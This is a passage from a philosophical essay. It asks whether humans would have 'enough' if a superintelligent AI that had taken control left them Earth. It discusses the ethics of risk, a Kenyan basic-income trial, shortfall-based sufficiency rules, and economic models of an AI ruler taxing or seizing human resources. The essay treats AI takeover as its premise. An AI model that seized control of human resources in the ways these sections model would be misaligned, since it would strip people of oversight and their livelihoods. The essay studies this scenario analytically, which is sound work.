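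Still, many of us would not want to be in the second situation, even with a promise that the loss would never come. Daemen's idea about true beliefs may explain why. The deceived humans are wrong about something very important to them, and philosophers often count knowledge among the things that make a life go well. But risk plays no special role in this explanation. Humans in the third situation, who are safe but think they aren't, would be just as badly informed. If we think the deceived humans are worse off than the needlessly frightened ones in some further respect, false belief cannot be the reason.

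The deception might also harm people in practical ways. If they knew about the risk, they could prepare for a partial withdrawal, perhaps by having fewer children or by enjoying in their own lifetimes what they would otherwise have saved. They might also try to bargain with the AI. These responses are valuable only because the loss might come, so they don't support the idea that risk is bad even when the loss never comes. The knowledge would have been most useful before the AI took control, when people could still have refused.

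I think a bigger difficulty comes from the number of generations. If the annual chance of withdrawal is 1 per cent, the chance that the allotment lasts for a thousand years is less than one in 20,000. But most of the people who live on it before the end will lose nothing, and Herington would find nothing wrong with their lives as long as they were calm and confident. Only the people alive when the withdrawal came would have worse lives. We could know at the start that this arrangement was almost certain to end in disaster and still find nothing wrong with almost any life lived under it.

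So even if Herington is right about Bao, it does not follow that humans in variant A have enough. We have to judge whether a share is enough while the future is still open, and he agrees that from that position it is better to be Carol.

### When somebody else imposes the risk

Nobody gave Ava and Bao their heart defects. Herington deliberately chose a case like this because he thinks risks imposed by other people confuse the issue. Imposing a risk on someone, he says, plausibly wrongs her even if the risk never harms her, because it shows disrespect for her as a moral and political equal. Our reactions to such cases may then be reactions to the wrong, and so poor evidence about her well-being. But on the Earth allotment the risk comes from an agent, so humans may have a complaint that Bao did not.

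Bowen's main case is a possible example of such a complaint. A woman comes into her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette with her. The gun does not fire, and the woman never does it again. Everyone should agree that she did something seriously wrong, although her housemate slept through it and was not injured. Bowen argues that treating the risk as a harm cannot explain the wrong. An AI that held a yearly lottery with a small chance of ending the allotment would wrong humans in much the same way, even if the allotment never ended and they never learned of the lottery.

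Variant A is less clear than the lottery, because the AI only leaves Earth alone. Humans are at risk because it may come to want something different. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some risks wrong people and also harm them by setting back their interest in dignity. She confines her argument to risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and with the aim of bringing about the harm. It would cover an AI that was stopped while trying to take back the Earth, but not one that has no such aim and remains free to adopt it.

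Other philosophers appeal to autonomy, and their arguments do not require a hostile aim. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on the trap, it takes away the safe option of walking there, and enough traps would leave people with nowhere safe to go. Seth Lazar argues that the more we depend on luck, the less control we have over our lives. Both arguments seem to apply to the allotment, where people's lives depend on what an AI continues to want.

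Bowen objects that such accounts cannot explain what is wrong with playing roulette with a baby, who has no autonomy to lose. The sleeping housemate is not choosing anything either, so it is unclear which option she loses. His objection suggests a distinction between two versions of variant A. If the AI would withdraw the allotment in response to something humans did, such as building spacecraft, the risk would close off that option, as a trap does. If it might withdraw the allotment for reasons unrelated to human actions, humans would still depend on luck, as Lazar says, but no option would be more dangerous than any other.

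None of these arguments gives humans grounds for complaint in variant B, because an AI that is certain to stay kind exposes them to no risk. Daemen also distinguishes security from control. We can be sure of good weather at the weekend without controlling the weather, and humans in variant B could likewise be sure of the allotment without controlling it.

### The basic income experiment in Kenya

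If believed and felt security are good for people, a longer guarantee should change how they live long before it runs out. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing this with an experiment in Bomet and Siaya, two of the poorer counties of rural Kenya. Before it began, 85 per cent of households there said they had gone hungry at least once in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups, and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, made the payments.

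- In 44 villages, with about 5,000 people, every adult was to receive $0.75 a day in monthly instalments for 12 years. This was enough for basic food and perhaps some health and school costs.
- In 80 villages, with about 8,800 people, every adult received the same monthly payment for only 2 years.
- In 71 villages, also with about 8,800 people, every adult received about $500 within two months, which was worth roughly as much as the two years of payments.
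- In 100 villages, with about 11,000 people, nobody received anything.

Each adult received the money separately, so a woman who left her partner could take her remaining payments with her. Payments began in the first half of 2018. The main survey ran from October 2019 to January 2020, just before the two-year payments ended, and reached 97 per cent of the sampled households. By then people in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only those with the twelve-year promise expected more. Any difference between the two-year and twelve-year villages would therefore mostly reflect whether people expected further payments.

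The twelve-year villages had 25 per cent more businesses outside farming than the unpaid villages, and the net revenue of such businesses nearly doubled. People did not work less overall, but they moved from working for wages to working for themselves. The effects on business were smaller in the two-year villages. Households there bought more household goods, while those with the twelve-year promise put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. This is roughly what we would expect if people with a longer guarantee were more willing to invest.

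The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The gaps between the two-year and twelve-year villages in number of businesses, revenue and costs had p-values a little under 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Banerjee and colleagues expected from the start that their study would be too small to reliably detect differences between the paid groups.

The twelve-year group had more security, but it could also expect six times as many payments. Banerjee and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which some households could start a profitable business by first paying a fixed cost. In a simulation where the cost is $2,900, households with a long income save up and pay it, while those with a short income never do, because their payments would stop soon after the business opened. If the cost is only $1,450, both kinds of household start right away. Nobody in the model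 is uncertain about their income, so the model can produce the difference between the groups without giving security any value of its own.

In a cleaner test, researchers would promise two groups the same payments for the same period but warn one group that the payments could stop at any time. Still, under the model, a short horizon could matter on the Earth allotment because projects with high upfront costs and slow returns may not be worth starting, even for people who aren't anxious about the allotment ending.

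OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), an American broadcaster's account of the results, reports that villagers who got the money as a lump sum opened more businesses and earned more from them than those with the twelve-year promise. Banerjee and colleagues do not find this lead statistically significant, but the lump sum did about as much for business as the promise. Having resources in hand may therefore be as useful as a long promise of more. That would be a reason for an AI to hand over resources outright instead of supplying them year by year, although it could presumably take them back as easily as it could stop supplying them.

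The effects on people's state of mind are more mixed. All three kinds of payment reduced depression, but the lump sum reduced it only about half as much as the twelve-year payments. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had invested their lump sum knew they had nothing to fall back on if the investment failed. This fits the idea that expecting future support is good for people now. But happiness rose by about 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale in all three groups, and life satisfaction improved most clearly in the two-year villages, where the payments were about to end.

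Another puzzling result concerned locus of control, which is how far people think their own actions determine what happens to them. It fell most in the twelve-year villages, and the fall was statistically significant only there. The researchers do not establish that people who depend on a distant benefactor, even a generous and reliable one, feel less in charge of their lives, and one measure in one survey is not enough to support that conclusion.

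The experiment provides no evidence about Bao's case, because no survey could find that a risk had made people worse off if it had no effect on what they believe, feel or experience. So the results can bear on believed and felt security, but not on whether Finkelstein and John are right about actual security. Even the people with the longest payments had no strict guarantee, since GiveDirectly had promised the money but still controlled it. The researchers thought that twelve years would feel like forever, at least at first, and people could act on the promise because they believed it.

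The villagers also knew when the payments were due to stop, whereas humans in variant A have no such date. A household with two years of income can plan for the third. Tenants without a lease, or workers whose employer can dismiss them without notice, would be a closer comparison. Daemen points out that a permanent contract is valuable partly as a sign of the employer's recognition and trust, and a known end date does not affect that sign in the same way as the power to dismiss someone at will. Unlike humans on the allotment, though, most tenants and workers can look for another landlord or employer.

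The experiment also covered only people who were alive when it began. Teenagers aged 15 to 17 in the twelve-year villages learned that their payments would start when they turned 18, but nobody born after the payments began could turn 18 before the payments ended. This may not matter much for the villages, which can carry on without the money as they did before, but it would matter a great deal for humanity, because a withdrawal of the whole Earth would leave no later generation to recover.

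## How can a threshold for having enough take account of risk?

In variant A of the Earth allotment, humans live above the sufficiency threshold today but may one day fall far below it. To judge whether they have enough before we know what will happen, we need a rule that combines how well they would live in each possible outcome with how likely that outcome is. There are at least four candidate rules.

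- Under the expected-level rule, we average the levels people might reach, counting each in proportion to its probability. People have enough if the average reaches the threshold.
- Under the probability test, people have enough if their chance of staying above the threshold for the stated period reaches a set figure, such as 95 per cent.
- Under the shortfall rule, the best arrangement is the one with the smallest expected shortfall, which is how far below the threshold people might fall multiplied by the probability of that fall.
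- Under the two-minimum rule, we keep level and security apart, as on the height-and-width chart, and people have enough only if each reaches its own minimum.

Suppose the threshold is 10 on some scale of how well people live, and that all humans together will get one of three arrangements. The gamble gives them a 90 per cent chance of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of 0. The modest share guarantees them 12, and the meagre share guarantees them 9.

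| | Expected level | Chance of reaching 10 | Expected shortfall | Expected shortfall using square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 90 | 90% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Modest share | 12 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Meagre share | 9 | 0% | 1 | 0.16 |

The gamble does best under the expected-level rule, which, like expected functioning, does not reflect the risk of falling below the threshold. If the gamble paid 1,000, people would count as having enough even with a 98 per cent chance of losing everything, because their expected level would still be 20.

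The gamble fails the probability test if we require a 95 per cent chance of having enough, and passes if we require 90. A different weakness of the test is that it ignores how far below the threshold people fall, so a 5 per cent chance of dropping to 9.9 counts the same as a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

If security means the chance of staying above the threshold, the two-minimum rule passes and fails the same arrangements as the probability test, because anyone with a high enough chance of staying above the threshold must already be above it today. The rule is still useful for identifying what is wrong in each case, since people on the gamble need protection, while people on the meagre share need more to live on. It differs from the probability test only if security means something other than a probability, such as control over whether the allotment is withdrawn.

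### Adding up shortfalls

The shortfall rule has the most developed theory. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, start from a list of possible states of the world, each with a fixed probability, and a number for how well each person would live in each state. The threshold is the same for everyone in every state. Within a state, they measure how far each person falls below the threshold, add up these shortfalls and leave out everyone who has enough. They then multiply each state's total by its probability and add up the results:

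Expected shortfall = sum over states of [probability of the state × sum over people below the threshold of (g(threshold) − g(level))]

The function g, which can be any continuous increasing function, converts a person's level into its moral importance. If g leaves levels unchanged, the gamble and the meagre share tie, because a 10 per cent chance of falling 10 units short matters as much as falling 1 unit short for certain. If g is concave, each extra unit matters less than the one before, so the importance of a shortfall grows faster than its size. If g is the square root function, the gamble's expected shortfall is about twice that of the meagre share.

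"Ex post" in the title means that we look at how people fare in each state before we average. The expected-level rule averages first, which hides a small chance of disaster. The result still depends on the number we give to the disaster, which the formula does not determine. If withdrawal meant death and we scored it at −1,000 instead of 0, the gamble's expected shortfall on the unchanged scale would be 101, and the meagre share would be far better.

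Adler and colleagues describe two main versions of the rule. The lexical version compares expected shortfalls first and considers how far people rise above the threshold only if the shortfalls are equal. When g leaves levels unchanged, the expected shortfalls are equal and the gamble wins on the tie-breaker. When g takes square roots, the meagre share has the smaller expected shortfall, so it wins however large the gamble's prize.

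The upper-limit version has no tie-breaker. Once everyone is sure of reaching the threshold, nothing further matters, so getting 10, 12 or a million for certain is equally good. This extends the negative thesis to risky choices.

The headcount version maximizes the expected number of people at or above the threshold. If everyone shares the same fate, it gives the same ranking as the probability test. In one example, with a threshold of 10, two people face an even chance of both having 0 or both having 30. A second arrangement raises the bad outcome from 0 to 5, and a third also raises the good outcome from 30 to 35. The headcount version ranks all three equally. Under the upper-limit version, the gain from 0 to 5 is an improvement but the gain from 30 to 35 is not, while under the lexical version both are improvements.

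### The conditions behind the rule

Adler and colleagues prove that a ranking meets the following conditions if and only if it is a lexical shortfall rule of their kind.

- If there is no risk, an arrangement that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, "well-being makes a positive contribution to moral betterness".
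- It makes no difference who occupies which position, because only the overall pattern counts.
- Small changes cannot cause sudden reversals as long as everyone stays on the same side of the threshold.
- People who would fare the same under both arrangements, in every state, have no influence on which is better.
- Whatever happens below the threshold decides the comparison, unless there is a tie.
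- On each side of the threshold taken separately, we rank arrangements by the expected value of a single social score.

Their theory depends mostly on the fourth condition, which they defend with the example of Cleopatra. Discovering that illness had made her life miserable should not change which policies we adopt today.

The last condition applies to each side of the threshold separately because a single score cannot cover both. Suppose one person has some level between 9 and 10, and everyone else has either 11 or 12. At each of that person's levels, the score must be higher when the others have 12, so there is a gap between the two scores. Since shortfalls have absolute priority, raising the one person even slightly must matter more than raising all the others from 11 to 12, so the gaps for different levels cannot overlap. Each gap would then have to contain a different fraction, but there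 are uncountably many levels between 9 and 10 and only countably many fractions, so no such score exists.

Under the lexical version, a million for certain is better than 12 for certain, but a million with a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling below the threshold is worse than 12 for certain. Adler and colleagues accept that their rule may therefore lead to sudden large changes of policy after small changes in circumstances. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory*, suggest that this matters morally because continuity, the requirement that small differences have small effects, can express Aristotle's principle that we should treat like cases alike.

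The upper-limit version is continuous and has a single score only because it gives no value to anything above the threshold. Under this version, the million is no better than the 12 even without risk, so a tiny risk makes it only slightly worse.

### Is absolute priority too demanding?

A vast allotment that gave everyone a level of a million, but carried a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, would have an expected shortfall of 0.00000001 per person. The modest share has an expected shortfall of 0, so it is better than the vast allotment on both the lexical and the upper-limit versions. A guaranteed level of exactly 10 would be too.

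This view has some merit. If eight billion people each faced a separate one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, we would expect about eight of them to do so. It is fair to ask why they should lose everything so that people who already have enough can have more.

But Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, shows that this reasoning turns a social minimum into a maximum. He assumes that we can give all healthy people enough income, that we can never prevent every illness, accident and crime that pushes someone below the threshold, and that spending more will always prevent some of them. Lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour inconveniences drivers very little and saves a few people from death or serious injury. So we must keep lowering it until the roads are completely safe, cars are gone, or slower traffic pushes more people below the threshold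 than it saves. The same reasoning applies to everything people enjoy above the threshold, so we end up spending it all on harder and harder cases.

Widerquist thinks a higher second threshold would not help much, because everyone's level would then stop there. The tie-breaker in the lexical version does not help either, because exact ties hardly ever occur with real risks. If the AI offered to make withdrawal very slightly less likely in return for everything humans had above the threshold, the lexical rule would require humans to accept.

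A rule that gives absolute priority to shortfalls below a threshold can favour an option that everyone might reject, even when everyone faces the same risk. Suppose the threshold is 10, and everyone gets either 10 for certain or a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of 9. The rule ranks the certain 10 higher, although the gamble gives each person an expected level of about 990. People end up equal to each other under both options, so nobody gains at another's expense. Adler and colleagues prove that this clash between absolute priority and people's expected interests is unavoidable. It also affects the upper-limit and headcount versions of the rule.

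How damaging this is depends on what the numbers measure. If they reflect people's attitudes to risk, each person would choose the higher expected level, and overruling everyone is hard to justify. If they measure only how well people live, someone could sensibly turn down a higher expected level to avoid a disaster. That makes it reasonable to choose the modest share over the original gamble, with its 10 per cent chance of ruin, but it does much less to justify giving up 1,000 to avoid a small chance of 9.

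Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this difficulty arises for every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another, not only for sufficientarianism. If the priority applies whenever there is any chance that the weightier consideration is at stake, the view becomes absurdly demanding, because almost everything has some chance of happening. Someone who had to avoid even a chance of breaking a promise could do nothing, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten. If the priority applies only when we are certain, it will almost never apply. If it applies above some cut-off probability, two acts can each be permissible while doing both is not, since two risks just below the cut-off can add up to one above it.

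This last objection is a problem for the probability test, which is a cut-off of this kind. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of withdrawal is 1 per cent, and two projects the AI is considering each carry a 0.9 per cent chance of ending the allotment. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a chance of about 1.8 per cent. The best reply is probably to apply the limit to the total risk over the whole period. Whether one project is acceptable then depends on whether the other goes ahead, and the paradox does not arise. However, the limit then has to cover every source of risk, including projects nobody has thought of yet.

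### Ways to soften the priority

One way to avoid absurd demands is to ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral Priorities Under Risk*, argues that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits Lee-Stronach with protecting such priorities by ignoring very small risks, and develops the idea further.

Smith also explains why we cannot treat the worst loss as infinitely bad. A doctor must choose among three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. She should choose the last. But if death were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be infinitely bad, and all three medicines would be equally bad. The shortfall rule avoids this mistake because its shortfalls are finite, so a smaller chance of the same loss is always better.

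Ignoring small risks works badly for an arrangement that has to last. If humans ignored a one-in-a-million chance of withdrawal every year for a million years, they would have ignored, in total, a 63 per cent chance of losing everything. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. On that view, if an AI held a yearly lottery over the Earth, humans perhaps could not ignore the risk, however many tickets there were, because drawing the fatal ticket would be no more abnormal than drawing any other.

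In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead use ordinary expected utility theory to defend absolute priorities. On Smith's explanation, each additional headache could add less badness than the one before, so that one headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾ and so on, while a death counts as −2. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death, but a small enough chance of death can be better than a certain headache. Smith objects that this places different values on different people's well-being, since the millionth person's headache counts for almost nothing.

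We can avoid that objection by limiting how much everything above the threshold can add to each person's life. Suppose the limit is 100 points, however rich the allotment, and losing everything counts as −10,000. An extremely rich allotment with a one-in-a-billion chance of loss is then much better than the modest share, but if the chance of loss is 1 per cent or more, no allotment is rich enough to make up for it. This gives us a reason to have a probability test and a way to set its cut-off, because the highest acceptable risk depends on how much life above the threshold could add compared with how bad the loss would be. These figures are invented, and people who disagree about them will disagree about the cut-off.

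Catastrophes may also deserve stricter treatment than road accidents. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a way to express the Precautionary Principle within decision theory by giving lexical priority to avoiding severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. Losing the whole Earth is a harm of this kind, and a rule for avoiding it need not apply to every car trip. The rule would still need an answer to Huemer, since everything humans could do has some chance of ending in catastrophe.

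### When everyone loses at once

Suppose one AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking back the whole Earth. Another is certain to take back one region, chosen by lot, where 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) lives, and will then leave everyone else alone for good. Before the draw, each person has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in either case, and the expected shortfall is the same.

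Adler and colleagues show that their theory has to treat such cases alike. In their example, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 2 or 0. In one arrangement they always get the same amount, and in the other, one gets 2 whenever the other gets 0. Swapping Bob's outcomes turns one arrangement into the other without changing either person's prospects, so the two are equally good under the theory.

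The economist Marc Fleurbaey disagrees, because in the first arrangement Ann and Bob always end up equal and in the second they never do. He thinks it is better for people to share the same fate. For the Earth allotment, this view would favour the 1 per cent chance that everyone loses, since nobody would end up worse off than anybody else.

Humanity's claim to persist favours the opposite choice. Humanity would survive the lottery, since 99 per cent of humans would still be there, but a withdrawal of the whole Earth would leave nobody. Someone who cares about humanity's survival therefore has a reason to want people's fates to be separate, and the shortfall rule cannot take account of that reason.

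The condition that unaffected people have no influence explains why. Suppose Ann and Bob each stand for half of humanity. Whether Ann's half is alive matters far more to humanity's survival if Bob's half has died than if it is doing well. So the best prospect for Ann's half depends on the prospects of Bob's half, even if nothing we do will change them, and the condition forbids this. Cleopatra's misery is irrelevant to what we owe living people, but that doesn't show that the fate of everyone else is irrelevant to whether humanity survives.

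Adler and colleagues also assume a fixed number of people and leave uncertainty about that number to later work. Someone who is never born has no shortfall, so the rule gives no weight to the later generations who would not exist if the whole Earth were withdrawn.

That doesn't mean humanity should simply choose the lottery, which is certain to ruin 80 million people. Where the individual claims are exactly balanced, humanity's claim can settle the choice. If the region held 2 per cent of the population, the lottery would ruin twice as many people on average as the 1 per cent risk to everyone, and humanity's claim would have to outweigh the extra 80 million people ruined. Reasonable people will disagree about whether it would.

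However, we can decide whether an allotment is enough without settling how to weigh the two claims against each other. We can apply the probability test once to each person's chance of staying above the threshold and once to humanity's chance of continuing, with a different required probability and period for each. A 1 per cent chance of disaster might be acceptable to one person over her lifetime and still be too high for humanity as a whole.

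### How risk adds up over time

So far the chance of withdrawal has been a single number, but humans would face the risk every year. Let h be the chance of withdrawal in a given year if it has not happened before. If h never changes, the chance that the allotment lasts T years is (1 − h)ᵀ.

| Annual chance of withdrawal | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
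|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the annual chance of losing the allotment were 0.1 per cent, most people now alive would probably die of something else, but the allotment would probably be gone within a thousand years. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century, the annual chance of loss can be no higher than about 1 in 2,000. For the same chance of lasting 10,000 years, it can be no higher than about 1 in 200,000. How demanding the probability test is therefore depends heavily on the stated period, which we must choose on grounds other than arithmetic.

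Two of the other rules give odd results over long periods. Suppose humans live at a level of 100, the threshold is 10, and the allotment has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year. Their expected level stays above 10 for about 2,300 years, so under the expected-level rule they have enough until then, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that the allotment will have ended by that time. If they lived at a level of 1,000, the same rule would count them as having enough for about 4,600 years, though the allotment would be no safer.

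The shortfall rule has the opposite difficulty: it does not account for how long the allotment lasts. Suppose we extend the rule to whoever is alive when the withdrawal comes. With a constant annual chance of either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, withdrawal is bound to come eventually, and it will ruin one generation. If that generation is equally large in both cases, the expected shortfalls over unlimited time are identical, even though the allotment lasts about 100 years on average in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

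An allotment with the same chance of withdrawal every year has no chance of lasting for ever if that chance is above zero, however small. But lasting for ever does not require zero risk every year. The main formal result is that an allotment has some chance of lasting for ever if and only if its annual chances of withdrawal add up to a finite total and none of them is 100 per cent.

Suppose the annual chance that the allotment ends starts at 0.1 per cent and then falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, so that it is 0.099 per cent in the second year and about 0.037 per cent after a century. Over all future years, the annual chances add up to 10 per cent, with about nine-tenths of that total falling in the first 230 years. The allotment then has about a 90 per cent chance of never ending, the same as its chance of lasting a century if the annual chance stayed at 0.1 per cent.

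The total of the annual chances is the first year's chance divided by the rate at which the chance falls. If the annual chance started at 0.1 per cent but fell by only 0.1 per cent of its value each year, the total would be 1 and the chance of lasting for ever would be about 37 per cent.

The yearly chance of losing the allotment can also fall too slowly. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 1,001 in the second, 1 in 1,002 in the third and so on, approaching zero. The chance of keeping the allotment for T years is then 999/(999 + T), which is about 50 per cent after 1,000 years and 9 per cent after 10,000, and also approaches zero. So a promise that the allotment will become safer every year is not enough to give humanity a chance of keeping it for ever. Humanity has such a chance only if the yearly risks fall fast enough for their sum to be finite.

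The chance of withdrawal may also seem to fall when nothing about the AI has changed. Suppose humans think it equally likely that the AI will never withdraw the allotment and that it has a constant 1 per cent chance of doing so each year. They should then put the chance of withdrawal in the first year at 0.5 per cent. If the allotment is still there after a century, they should be about 73 per cent confident that the AI will never withdraw it, and their estimate of the annual chance should fall to about 0.27 per cent. They would be right to trust the AI more than their ancestors did, but if it is the kind that might withdraw the allotment, the chance that it will do so in the next year is still 1 per cent.

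## Would an AI that could take the allotment back leave it in place?

Whether variant A passes the probability test depends on what the AI is likely to want and how that might change. Some people expect it to leave Earth alone because it would give up almost nothing by sparing humans. Others expect it to treat humans as a sensible ruler treats taxpayers, taking some of what they produce but not so much that they stop producing it.

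### The cost of sparing humans

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not be short of goods or skilled labour. In the long run only matter, energy and time would limit it, and humans on Earth would use a minute part of what it had. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is only one star. The AI would therefore need to care about humans only very slightly to think them worth keeping.

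Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing, which might leave later systems with some slight concern for humans. People who make this argument compare humans to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few of us would want to wipe out if leaving it alone were safe and took almost no resources. Humans do treat many animals badly, but they respond that species tend to die out when protecting them takes a lot of resources or when nobody notices the damage, and that farm animals suffer because people want their meat. A superintelligence, they argue, would have no use for humans and so no reason to farm them.

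Sceptics reply that an AI might not leave the allotment in place even if doing so took very little of its resources. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to a $10 billion fortune, is about $4.50, yet most of us could not get that from a billionaire by asking. The comparison is imperfect, since millions of people could ask the billionaire for money, while there is only one humanity. But that difference helps only if humanity would stand out among all the things an AI might care about slightly. Rich people do spend money on things that are useless to them, as when a billionaire paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor, but they choose which things.

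An AI that cared a little about humanity might not choose the Earth allotment either, because it could preserve humans with fewer resources. It could store scans of people's brains, or only human genes and a record of human culture, use the planet for something else and bring humans back when it was convenient. Humanity might then continue even though everyone now alive had died. So the argument that preserving humanity would take few resources gives some reason to hope that humanity will persist, but much less reason to hope that people on Earth will go on living above the threshold.

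How much an AI would give up by sparing Earth also depends on which resources are scarce. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so the loss would be large for an AI that needed rock and had not yet left the inner Solar System. The AI could lose even more if sparing Earth delayed its spread through space. By one estimate, the expansion of the universe carries a galaxy out of reach every few years, so a ten-year delay would lose the AI a few galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

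Humans might also be dangerous to a ruling AI, since they could build a rival. The ruling AI would probably have enough resources to watch every person on Earth with small drones, but humans guarded that closely would hardly be governing themselves. Guarding them would also have to be worth the effort, when getting rid of them might take even less.

Leaving the allotment in place would set the AI back most at the start, before it has other star systems and a secure lead over any rival. If humans got through that period, the argument that the AI would lose little by sparing them would be much stronger. The AI would still need a reason to spare them, either because it cared about them or because it had some other motive. One suggestion is that it might want to show aliens, or its own successors, that it treats weaker parties well. That would only work if the AI believed somebody was watching,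 and we have no idea whether it would.

### A ruler that takes only part

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

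- At first a human government can punish the AI. Stealing pays better than trade if the AI gets away with it and worse if it doesn't, so it trades as long as punishing it costs humans less than putting up with the theft.
- Next the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI is patient, it takes some of the zinc and leaves enough to stop people going.
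- Then humans have nowhere to go. A patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose all their zinc stop making much of it.
- Last, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no long-term stake in what humans produce.

Variant A is closest to the third step. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, T what it gains each year from taxing, and s the smaller amount it can take each later year from people it has already robbed. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taxing for ever is at least as good as stealing if

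T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. The AI might also gain by binding itself to a fixed tax, since people produce more when they trust that the tax won't rise.

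But a ruler that expects to live for ever may still think it could lose power. Suppose the AI in this example has a discount factor of 0.99, and each year there is some chance that a rival will take Earth from it. It will tax while that chance is below about 21 per cent and steal once it is higher. Humans would therefore be in most danger when the AI was about to lose power, and they might not know that it was.

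In the bleakest case, where the AI has a single opportunity, humans move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI takes everything. So they produce only what they need to live on, and the AI can steal that, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet made. It pays in advance if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring them. If ignoring them is worth 6 and the zinc is worth 10, it pays as long as it values a gain after the wait at 0.6 or more of the same gain now. Otherwise it leaves them at subsistence. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

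All of this depends on humans producing something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than humans can, it might leave that work to them because it has better uses for its computing power. Comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from trade, but not that humans would earn enough to live on. People need land, food and energy, and the AI might get far more out of the same land by covering it with machines. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because they cost more to feed than their work was worth.

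The bargaining trick in the bleakest case does not protect the planet either. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, but Earth already exists, so humans cannot threaten to withhold it. Thompson assumes that the AI would rather ignore people who produce only for themselves than rob them, but it would not ignore them if it wanted their land.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since in the Earth allotment the AI already controls everything else.

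Even where the model works, it does not predict the Earth allotment. A taxing ruler leaves people enough to keep them working, which might be far below the sufficiency threshold. Thompson extends the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this raised output. In the Earth allotment, humans live well and the AI takes nothing from them. A selfish ruler would have no reason to keep subjects on those terms, so the arrangement must depend on the AI caring about humans or on something else outside the model.

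### Why the AI might take the Earth back

Even if the AI cares enough about humans at the start to leave the allotment in place, its values could change as it learns, rewrites parts of itself or makes copies that develop differently. If such a change were equally likely in any year, the annual chance of withdrawal would stay level. A competent AI might well want to keep its present values, and the annual chance would fall if it became better at doing so. But those values might include only a slight concern for humans, just enough to leave them Earth while that meant giving up little.

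A later system might also replace the AI, and the replacement might not share its concern for humans. This risk is highest while designs are improving quickly, and it should fall once there is little left to improve. Early systems might slow the improvement, because they would face the problem humans face now of not knowing whether something smarter than them would share their values. They might refuse to go further until they had solved it. This is far from certain, because an AI might not be attached to its present values and might welcome a successor whose values it thought better.

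Competition between AIs could protect the allotment or endanger it. In Thompson's second step, rivals protect humans, who can take their work elsewhere. On the Earth allotment, humans could not leave without some AI's help and would have little to offer in return. AIs that wanted to grow as fast as possible might also outcompete those that held back, and use whatever was in their way. Sparing one planet would hardly slow an AI that had thousands of star systems, but it might matter in a close contest inside the Solar System. This danger should therefore fall if one AI wins or if the AIs agree on rules among themselves, as states do with some success. If competition continues indefinitely, the annual chance of losing the allotment stays level or jumps whenever fighting breaks out.

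Rising demand for Earth's resources is less likely to go away by itself. As the AI's projects grew, it would use up whatever was easier to get, and the annual chance of it taking the allotment back would rise until it could draw on other stars. After that, Earth would matter much less, and the chance should fall for a very long time, though it might rise again in the remote future as stars burned out.

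### Losing the Earth without anybody taking it

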